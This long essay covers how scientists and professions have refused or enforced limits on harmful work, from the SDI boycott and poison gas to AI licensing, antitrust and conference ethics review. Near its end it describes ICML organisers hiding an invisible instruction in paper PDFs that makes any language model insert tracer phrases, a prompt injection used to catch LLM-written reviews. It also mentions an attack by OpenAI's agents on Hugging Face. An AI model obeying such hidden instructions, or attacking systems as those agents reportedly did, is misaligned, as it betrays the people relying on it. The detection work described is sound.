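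The pledge spread quickly. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. In October, the Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses and that a third of Harvard's physicists had signed. By May 1986 the organisers counted 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In October 1986 a newspaper reported the organisers' latest count as nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. That report appears alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), a similar protest by computer scientists.

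Few professional norms have won such support among a field's leaders, but the programme did not depend on those leaders. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to its director, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic research and that only a small percentage of engineers had signed. The office that funded university work received about 3,000 inquiries after it began recruiting in 1985. One of its officials, Dwight Duston, told The Christian Science Monitor that he was not worried by "two or three universities that don't like what we're doing" (*'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*, 1985). Even at Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

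Officials had reasons to play down the boycott, and an inquiry does not necessarily lead to a contract. Still, Congress raised the programme's annual budget from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. It granted much less than Reagan requested, but there is no clear sign that a shortage of willing scientists held back the work.

A random telephone survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society helps explain why the boycott did not go further. Members thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many physicists who disliked SDI evidently saw no reason to stop colleagues from studying it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the signers' concern about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" about putting pressure on colleagues. Some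 opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea.

The boycott was hardest to join for the scientists whose refusal would have hurt the program most. Staff at government and industrial laboratories rarely chose their source of funding, so signing could have meant promising to resign. Instead, more than 1,600 laboratory scientists, many of them working on SDI, sent a letter to Congress in June 1986 asking the Senate to slow the growth of the program's funding, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun*. Like the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, they did not offer to stop work themselves. University researchers also had reason to be careful. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1985 that he was not keen to fund people who were outspoken in rejecting the department's aims, "even for basic research".

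David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for the US Navy, resigned from the programme's advisory panel on computing in June 1985. He argued that nobody could ever trust the shield's software because engineers could not test it under the conditions of a real attack. The remaining members reported that December that the software was feasible if the system was less centralised. The programme could therefore replace his advice, but his published essays were harder to answer because he understood military software and had no general objection to defence work.

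The United States never built the shield that Reagan described. Technical difficulty, cost and the end of the Cold War are more likely causes than the boycott. Scientists did contribute to the technical doubts, notably through a 1987 American Physical Society study of laser and particle-beam weapons, which did not require anyone to turn down money. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the study challenged several of the programme's basic assumptions.

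### The chemists who campaigned for gas

Professional bodies can also use their authority to oppose restraint. In June 1925, the United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. That August, according to a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society passed resolutions calling the ban a menace to humanity and to American security. They argued that gas was more humane than the "old butchery" of other weapons, and that ratification would hinder research for national defence.

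The ACS had close ties to the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which had brought university and industrial chemists into weapons research during the First World War. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the Service, and peace threatened the Service's survival. The protocol did not forbid anyone to develop, make or stockpile gas, so chemists could have continued their research. But they feared that Congress would not pay for a weapon the country had promised not to use. The society lobbied every senator, and Edgar Fahs Smith, a former chairman of an official subcommittee on chemical weapons, argued against the protocol to President Coolidge.

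In 1922, the Senate had approved a treaty with a similar ban on gas by 72 votes to none, though it never took effect because France did not ratify it. The government withdrew the protocol in December 1926, when it saw that it could not win a two-thirds majority. The chemists were only partly responsible. Veterans' organisations also campaigned against the protocol, and the Coolidge administration let 18 months pass between signature and debate without enlisting the support of the army and navy. But senators had little expert advice on the other side, which made them more likely to listen to the chemists.

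The protocol came into force in 1928 without the United States. The Harvard Crimson's *Geneva Protocol on CBW*, written while ratification was again under discussion, described it as one of the most closely observed agreements on warfare, with only three confirmed violations. Franck and his colleagues noted in 1945 that even the United States had not used its large stocks of poison gas. The American Chemical Society therefore failed to stop the norm from spreading, although it helped delay American ratification for decades. Its board and council reversed their position in a September 1970 resolution, after President Nixon had asked the Senate to approve the protocol. The United States ratified it in January 1975.

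If American chemists had refused to work on gas during the war, their army would probably still have got it. By March 1918 a group led by James Conant had found an efficient way to make mustard gas, but chemists at Cambridge were developing one at about the same time. The society's endorsement was harder to replace, because no other organisation could speak for so many American chemists.

### Whether refusal is futile

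The usual argument against refusing weapons work is that someone else will do it instead. This was true in Rotblat's case, and largely true for the physicists who boycotted SDI, even the eminent ones.

The best reply is that a refusal can be valuable even if it only delays a weapon. The American physicists who withheld the carbon measurement could not prevent Germany from repeating it, but in a war that might be over in a few years, any time their enemy lost could have been decisive. A refusal is most likely to cause a delay when few people have the necessary skill and they refuse before training others or writing down their methods.

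Scientists who refuse weapons work can also tell the public what the government will not. Rotblat left academic nuclear physics for medicine after the war, but he still understood bombs. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. From a Japanese scientist's analysis of the dust, Rotblat worked out how the bomb was built and realised that it was far more powerful than he had told BBC viewers. He published his conclusions despite official opposition. According to Brown, this work brought him together with the philosopher Bertrand Russell and led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss arms control. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Franck Report also came from scientists who formed the core of the group that founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,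 which published a censored version of the report in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors had removed several purely political passages, including a fear that other nations would see the United States as a new Germany.

These achievements do not depend entirely on refusal. Most of the scientists behind the Franck Report stayed in their jobs until the bomb was finished, and they understood the subject because they had helped to build it. Leaving can make a warning more credible, since the person has given something up, but it cuts off access to new information.

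Refusal may be most valuable when it supports a treaty. A government can replace an individual chemist more easily than a professional society whose position reassures the Senate. If the ACS had backed the Geneva Protocol in 1926, senators who wanted to reject it would have lost their most authoritative allies. Scientists who publicly refuse to build a weapon can similarly strengthen a treaty by making it harder for opponents to claim that experts consider the weapon necessary.

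## Disciplinary records: licensed professions and the limits of competition law

The American Chemical Society could tell senators what chemists thought about poison gas, but it had no say over who could work as a chemist. Doctors and psychologists need a licence to practise, and the boards that issue licences can end a career. These two professions should therefore be among the best placed to enforce a norm against harmful work, and both have tried, doctors over executions and psychologists over military interrogations.

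### How a licence works as a sanction

Practitioners usually hold a majority on the board that issues and revokes licences, but others do much of the enforcing. Hospitals turn away unlicensed surgeons, insurers refuse to cover them, and building inspectors reject drawings that lack a licensed engineer's seal. Private boards also certify specialists. No law requires anaesthesiologists to be certified, but most hospitals do, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

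American medical boards discipline thousands of doctors a year, mostly for offences such as negligence, improper prescribing and sexual misconduct. Engineering boards also act after disasters. When two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri's board revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the design. Such cases have victims who can complain, and hardly anyone defends the conduct. Boards find it harder to police professionals' involvement in executions and interrogations, because a government has asked for the work.

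In theory, the threat of losing certification is more than enough to keep anaesthesiologists from helping with executions. Suppose an anaesthesiologist earns $400,000 a year and would lose half of that for ten years after losing certification, a total of $2 million. If a state offers $20,000 for help with an execution, the threat should deter anyone who thinks the chance of detection is above 1%.

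### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association (AMA) has opposed doctors' involvement in executions for decades. Under its ethics code, a doctor may not choose the injection site, start the drip, prescribe or give the drugs, monitor the prisoner's vital signs or advise the people who do these things. A doctor may certify the death once someone else has declared it. The rule is unusually precise, but the AMA can expel only its own members, and most American doctors don't belong to it.

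Few doctors seem to have known about the rule. In a survey published in 2001, Neil Farber and colleagues asked 1,000 American physicians whether they would carry out actions that the AMA forbids. Of the 413 who replied, 41% said they would carry out at least one, and a quarter said they would carry out five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

Doctors may be less willing to take part in executions than their questionnaire answers suggest. In 2006, a federal judge ordered Missouri to have an anaesthesiologist supervise its lethal injections. The state wrote to 298 of them, and every one declined. In California that February, two anaesthesiologists withdrew on the eve of an execution when they learned that they might have to intervene if the prisoner woke up. The state called it off and has not executed anyone since. Neither group faced a serious threat to their licences,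 so conscience, professional identity and fear of publicity probably explain these refusals better than formal discipline.

State medical boards could have deterred doctors from taking part in executions by threatening to discipline them, but legislatures and courts stopped them. North Carolina's medical board announced in 2007 that it might discipline doctors who did more than attend an execution. The prison department sued, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that the board could not punish doctors for a role that state law required. Missouri passed a law in 2007 that hid the identities of the state's execution team and barred licensing boards from disciplining anyone on it. No state medical board is known to have punished a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection.

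The American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists, was harder to overrule because it is private. It made the AMA's rule a condition of certification from 15 February 2010. Stein's *Doctors' association draws line on lethal injections* reported that the board had decided to revoke the certificate of any member who took part in an execution, a harsher penalty than any other body had threatened. The board's own commentary, *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014), is milder, saying that certificates "may be revoked". The board takes no position on the death penalty itself, but argues that patients should never confuse an operating room with a death chamber.

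Some anaesthesiologists took the threat seriously. "It sure will deter me," said one doctor, whom Cook quotes from the *Washington Post*. Others thought the board had overreached. Stephen Smith, president of the Missouri Society of Anesthesiologists, told Missourinet (2010) that he agreed with the board's stance but not with punishing a colleague for a legal procedure. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) summarised an article in which two ethicists took a similar view. They accepted that private medical groups could censure or dismiss members, but thought taking away a certificate went too far. Certificates are meant to show hospitals that a doctor is competent, and helping with an execution does not make a doctor worse at anaesthesia.

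There is no public record of the board revoking a certificate on these grounds. The threat may have deterred everyone, or secrecy laws may have kept the board from learning who took part. If a state can cut the chance of detection below 1%, even the $2 million penalty in the example above no longer deters people from taking part.

Doctors largely kept to their norm against taking part in executions, but states found other staff, who were sometimes less skilled. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's procedure, in which a phlebotomist (a technician who draws blood) and an emergency medical technician inserted the needles. A federal appeals court had already allowed Missouri to proceed without an anaesthesiologist. American states carried out 46 executions in 2010 and more than 40 in 2025.

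Drug companies caused the states more trouble, because prison staff who could learn to insert a needle could not easily manufacture a drug. The only American maker of sodium thiopental, the usual anaesthetic, stopped producing it in 2011, and the European Union then restricted exports of drugs for executions. States had to delay executions, buy from small pharmacies in secret or change their methods.

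### Psychologists and interrogations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used psychologists to help with interrogations, some of which involved torture. At the military prison in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, psychologists and psychiatrists advised interrogators as part of the military's "behavioural science consultation teams".

A task force that the American Psychological Association (APA) set up in 2005 concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations as long as they did not take part in torture or other cruel treatment. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. Since 2002, the APA's ethics code had also allowed psychologists to follow the law or a governing authority's orders if they could not resolve a conflict with their ethical duties.

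In May 2006, by contrast, the American Psychiatric Association ruled that its members should not participate directly in interrogations, and the AMA adopted a similar rule the following month. The Pentagon responded that it would try to use only psychologists in the advisory role. The psychiatrists had kept themselves out of interrogations, but because the military could substitute one profession for the other, their refusal made psychologists' cooperation more valuable to it.

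Many psychologists objected to their association's position and in 2008 forced a ballot of the membership. Of those who voted, 59% supported barring psychologists from working at detention sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked on behalf of the detainees or an independent third party. The leadership accepted the result as policy but did not make it enforceable under the ethics code.

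The association eventually hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former prosecutor, to investigate. His 542-page report, published in July 2015, concluded that association officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethical guidelines loose enough not to constrain it. He thought their main motive was to please a department that employed many psychologists and funded others. Several people he criticised dispute his account and sued for defamation. But the decisions are public, and after each one the rules still allowed the military to continue.

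A month later, the association's governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of the year, the general in charge of Guantánamo had ordered a sharp reduction in psychologists' work with detainees. The association does not license anyone, so it could not remove these psychologists from their posts. The ban worked because it withdrew the approval the military had relied on to show that its methods were ethical.

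The ban came too late to protect most detainees. President Obama had already limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual in 2009, and only 107 prisoners remained at Guantánamo by the end of 2015. The general's order also went further than many psychologists wanted, because it stopped them from treating detainees as well as from taking part in interrogations.

Efforts to discipline individual psychologists failed almost completely. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, the psychologists who designed the CIA's harshest methods, ran a company that the agency paid $81 million. The association could not discipline Mitchell because he had left it in 2006, and Texas's licensing board dismissed a complaint against him for lack of evidence. John Leso, an army psychologist, was present at a notorious interrogation, according to official records. The association considered a complaint against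 him for almost seven years, then closed it without charges. New York's licensing office declined to investigate him, reasoning that advising interrogators was not the practice of psychology.

New York's answer shows a general limit of licensing. A board has power only over what the law defines as practice, and that definition usually involves a patient or client who needs protection. Harm to a prisoner, or to the public at large, may fall outside the definition.

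### Why computing has no such lever

American software engineers came closest to licensing in the late 1990s. Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998, and ACM was working with IEEE's computer society to define what a software engineer should know. In May 1999, ACM's council opposed licensing as premature. It argued that there was no agreed body of knowledge for an exam to test, and that a licence would give the public false confidence in software that nobody yet knew how to make reliable. ACM then withdrew from the joint project. David Parnas, who had resigned from the missile defence panel in 1985, favoured licensing.

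The national exam that followed in 2013 ended in 2019 because too few people took it. An exemption in most American states would have weakened it anyway. Engineers who work on their employer's own products generally do not need a licence, so most engineers in manufacturing have never held one. Unless lawmakers removed this exemption, a licensing law for AI might not cover anyone at the frontier developers.

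ACM and IEEE therefore have to rely on their codes. IEEE's code requires members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. But ACM investigates at most a handful of ethics complaints a year, and neither society is publicly known to have punished a member for building a dangerous system. The codes also seem to have little effect on their own, since developers in one experiment made similar choices whether or not they had seen ACM's code.

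A society can also take the side of a member who refuses. In 1972, the San Francisco area's new rail system, BART, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. That October, a fault in the control system caused a train to run off the end of the track. IEEE filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit, arguing that their duty to protect the public was implied in their employment contracts. The engineers settled before a court ruled on the argument, and IEEE later gave them an award. IEEE's intervention was rare and useful, but it came after the engineers had lost their jobs.

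### What competition law forbids

A professional body that gained power over AI work would also have to comply with competition law. The Sherman Act, the main such law in the United States, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification.

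The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade members to compete on price for a project. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do worse work, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that arguments against competition in an industry should be made to Congress. It also upheld an order that barred the society from issuing any opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, so the ruling limited what the society could publish as well as whom it could discipline. However, the Court accepted that some ethical rules could promote competition and be lawful under the rule of reason.

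Good motives did not help the lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) either. About 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who made much of their living defending poor people at public expense, stopped accepting new cases in 1983 until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients, and that their boycott was political speech. The Court ruled that the boycott was illegal *per se*, because competitors had agreed to withhold their services to get a higher price. It distinguished this boycott from one that the First Amendment had protected, in which black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. Researchers who refused dangerous work without asking for money would have a better case than the lawyers. Employees also have some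 protection under labour law that independent professionals lack.

State licensing boards have less immunity from federal competition law than they once assumed. The board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six of whose eight members were practising dentists, had sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The dentists said they were protecting the public, but whitening was also a profitable service that others were selling more cheaply. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it.

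These decisions suggest roughly how much legal risk a body of AI practitioners would run in the United States:

| Action | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a government to limit the work | Very low | The First Amendment protects petitions |
| One researcher or company stopping alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Publishing evidence that some work is dangerous | Low | Members remain free to decide |
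| Expelling members who ignore a safety standard | Moderate | Depends on whether the rule limits competition more than safety requires |
| Competing developers agreeing to pause | High | Courts may see a limit on output |
| Independent practitioners refusing work until they are paid more | High | The trial lawyers lost on this point |
| A board of practitioners shutting out rivals | High | The state must actively supervise it |

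A professional body can therefore forbid careless methods with less legal risk than it can forbid a whole line of business. Requiring members to test a model for dangerous abilities before release resembles a normal technical standard, while forbidding anyone to train a model above a certain size resembles a cap on production, however good the reason. The anaesthesiologists' rule is easier to defend because the board's members had no profitable execution business to protect from competitors.

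The law also penalises the features that make a restraint enforceable. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several versions of a scheme in which developers would pause when a model failed a safety test. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor who triggers the pauses are more defensible than a direct agreement, but they still make one company's output depend on another's test result. A formal pact with duties to notify, compliance checks and consequences for defection carries the most legal risk, because the features that would give companies in the threshold game a reason to trust each other would also help to prove a conspiracy in court.

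### The 2026 proposals to exempt safety agreements

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for developers to cooperate in slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action against all four companies. They claim that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that all of them may ask for regulation, but they object to rivals agreeing on a pace.

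*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including *Pacing the Frontier*, which they cited as an early sign of coordination because senior employees of several companies had signed it. The claim may fail, since expressing support for an idea on the same day is not obviously an agreement to carry it out. But a company's lawyers could now reasonably advise staff not to sign the next letter.

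Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. A bill already before Congress would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would allow two or more organisations to share information about serious AI risks and to agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. The risks include help with biological and other weapons, loss of human control, and AI systems that improve themselves in ways that could lead to such harms.

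To qualify for the exemption, participants would have to tell the Justice Department before any joint delay what the risk was and how far the restriction would go. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The bill takes its definition of an eligible organisation from a 2015 cybersecurity law, which covers non-profit groups and individuals as well as companies, so a learned society could probably use the exemption too.

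Supporters of the bill say that fear of competition law already prevents useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors' institute advised on the bill, quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. According to the testimony, the group's members had discussed how to spot rivals copying their models' abilities but, because of concerns about competition law, had not discussed how to counter it. The government could issue guidance instead, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014, but guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress passed an exemption for cybersecurity the year after that guidance.

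Opponents of the exemption doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. However, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill.

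Lawyers outside the companies mostly favour more modest measures than a special exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of competition experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might bar agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

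There are two other ways round the problem. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can authorise developers to coordinate on safety. Because of the dentists' case, a state that did so would have to supervise the arrangement closely. Felstead prefers a federal law that obliges developers to stop at defined danger points, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Such a law would make the government the enforcer instead of the profession.

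### Licensing AI engineers

A licence would place the duty on individuals. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need one, as doctors do. Applicants would complete standardised training and demonstrate their competence. Once licensed, they would have to follow technical and ethical standards written by the profession, and could lose their livelihood for falling short. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to help hospitals with COVID-19. Reviewers later judged none of them ready for patients and found basic errors in their training or testing that would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

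The proposal is also meant to protect engineers from their employers. Sharma said in an interview with Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that engineers could refuse an order that broke professional standards without having to resign. A Lawfare article making the same case describes the standards as a shield against directives to build more or faster. An employer can easily replace one objector, but this could become much harder if every qualified candidate were bound by the same rule and had to refuse as well. For this to work, the law would have to forbid the employer from using unlicensed staff, or from giving the task to an AI system without a licensed engineer's approval.

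The British Computer Society (BCS), Britain's chartered institute for IT, made a related appeal in September 2026. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, argued that AI needed the kind of qualifications, codes and oversight that govern medicine, law and engineering. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that she cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Four out of five BCS members in a recent survey wanted some recognised ethical training or certification. But most of those members do not build frontier models, and their wanting certification does not mean they would accept that someone could revoke it.

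Logan's plan is also narrower than Sharma's. The BCS leads a consortium that is helping to establish a profession of AI assurance, whose members check whether systems are safe. Auditors can be powerful if investors, insurers or regulators insist on their approval, and a few hundred auditors would be easier to organise than all AI engineers. However, a developer can still build a system that auditors would reject, and may not show it to them until the dangerous work is done.

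ACM's 1999 objection still applies. A board cannot fairly punish someone for breaking a standard that experts have not agreed on, and nobody has a reliable method for proving that a frontier model is safe. Sharma accepts that licensing is no quick fix and that engineers would first need to build a community that shares knowledge across companies. A board could start with less disputed duties, such as keeping records of safety tests and not hiding their results, and could discipline someone for falsifying a test before experts agree on how to make AI safe.

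Licensing also keeps people out. A 2015 White House review reported that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16% in the studies it examined, and that stricter licensing improved quality in only two of twelve studies. Many capable machine learning researchers are self-taught or trained in other sciences. A long qualification would exclude some of them, while large companies could pay for their staff to obtain it. This is a serious drawback for most products, but fewer entrants might be an advantage in the most dangerous research, which is an argument for licensing only a narrow class of work.

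The APA's record shows how an employer can capture a profession. Frontier developers could influence an AI board more easily than the Pentagon influenced psychologists, since they employ most of the people with the relevant expertise and pay many of them partly in shares. Adding outsiders to the board and having the state actively supervise it would help, and the board has a legal reason to want supervision because of the dentists' case. Doctors have another protection that AI engineers lack, because a doctor under pressure from a hospital still has to face the patient. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental professor and visiting researcher at Google, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI practitioners may never meet the people most affected by their work.

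Sharma's licence would cover commercial products, but the most worrying step may be research that a company conducts internally and never sells. Similarly, New York's licensing office dismissed the complaint against Leso because his work did not fit the legal definition of practice. A licensing law aimed at dangerous AI would have to cover training and automated research as well as finished products.

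Finally, the work could move abroad. A state could deny licences to engineers in California, but it could not stop a laboratory in Beijing or Abu Dhabi from hiring them. Sharma told Gosier that the United States would not slow down unless its competitors also agreed to, and that China was already producing models of comparable power. This objection is weaker for rules that are easy to comply with, such as honest reporting of tests, because few companies would relocate to avoid them. It is strongest for a rule that would make a developer give up a valuable line of research.

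## Institutional records: what machine learning conferences and repositories have enforced

No licensing board can stop a machine learning researcher from practising, but researchers who want academic credit depend on conference organisers, who decide which papers to accept, and arXiv's moderators, who decide which to post. They have rules about the harm research might do and about how authors and reviewers behave. In 2026 a single conference rejected almost 500 papers because reviewers had broken its rules. Where organisers have counted rejections on ethical grounds, they have found only a few a year.

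### GPT-2 and the idea of holding back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. Researchers at the time normally released their models in full. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but held back the largest one, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

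By then, a model of the same size was already public. In August, two graduate students had released a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. The delay did OpenAI little harm, and no other developer had agreed to delay its own releases.

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to turn such one-off decisions into shared practice. It made six recommendations to researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. It also described how researchers could hold work back by waiting until safeguards were ready, releasing the work in stages, announcing a release date in advance, or publishing only when another group was close to the same result. The Partnership accepted that these methods would mostly gain time.

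It also explained why the customs of computer security don't transfer easily. Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker before telling the public. But nobody can fix the flaw in human eyesight that a realistic fake video exploits.

Researchers who withhold or delay their work alone can also lose by it. A rival may launch a similar system during the delay, or a conference that requires open data may reject their paper if they withhold data. They may also lose credit for a discovery, a problem that Szilard's friends tried to solve in 1939. The Partnership also warned that a company might cite responsibility as a pretext for protecting its trade secrets, but it could not penalise anyone who ignored its advice.

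### Impact statements and ethics review

NeurIPS required every paper for its 2020 meeting to include a statement of the work's possible good and bad effects on society. The organisers also warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, in a passage quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*.

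The NeurIPS organisers recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who examined only papers that had strong technical reviews and that someone had flagged. According to results quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, thirteen papers qualified for review. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. NeurIPS received just under 9,500 submissions that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), so it rejected about one in 2,400 on ethical grounds.

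Authors doubted that the statements mattered. In the survey *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed that nobody took the statements into account, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. They had some reason for doubt, since the organisers had said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, though they could still reject it over the ethics of the research itself. This distinction may explain why *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) describes rejection solely on ethical grounds as impossible in 2020, although the organisers counted four such rejections.

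In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, however weak it was technically. The organisers' own figures show how the system grew:

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Just under 9,500 | 13 (only those with strong technical reviews) | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1, plus 1 partly on these grounds in a separate datasets track |
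| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | No count given |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | No count given |

The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from the 2023 ethics chairs (NeurIPS, 2023). The 2022 chairs had earlier given a slightly higher total of 500 flagged papers. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), they say the problems with four papers in the datasets track were serious enough that they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance, but they left the final decision to that track's chairs.

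Language processing conferences have similar records. In 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) flagged 391 papers, sent 75 for full ethics review and recommended rejecting four, according to its *2024Q3 Reports*. Its North American chapter (NAACL) conditionally accepted seven papers in 2021 and eventually rejected one, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*.

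Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more than the one or fewer expected by chance, but still a poor basis for punishing anybody. Ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both ethics reviewers found no problem in about 35% of the papers they shared, and they split over another 26%. Reviewers also missed papers on surveillance and papers that used withdrawn datasets, which the organisers had to find by keyword search late in the process.

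The low number of rejections was also deliberate. Bengio and colleagues called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive", and when work was technically important, the following year's chairs preferred to guide its authors rather than penalize them. Ethics reviewers usually asked authors to discuss a problem more fully or to document their data. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 met the conditions.

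Counting rejections therefore misses some of the effect. Authors may have dropped a dubious dataset before submitting, and Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own internal reviews. But most of the problems reviewers raised concerned consent, privacy, bias, copyright or the treatment of paid workers, which matter a great deal to the people affected but have little to do with mass killing or loss of control over AI.

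The 2026 rules contain one clear prohibition on dangerous work. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Authors can satisfy this by describing a different goal, such as a civilian use for a better method of recognising vehicles in drone footage. The code of ethics has no rule against research on AI systems that build their successors, and a paper on training more capable models would raise no objection under it unless the models had a more specific harmful use. Authors must still complete the checklist, but they no longer need a section on broader impacts.

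### Rules that conferences do enforce

Organisers have been much stricter about reviewing. In 2026, ICML let reviewers choose between two policies on large language models. One banned them entirely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then tried to detect reviews written by language models. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would usually submit both phrases. The chance of picking a particular pair was below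 one in ten billion, and a person checked every match. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

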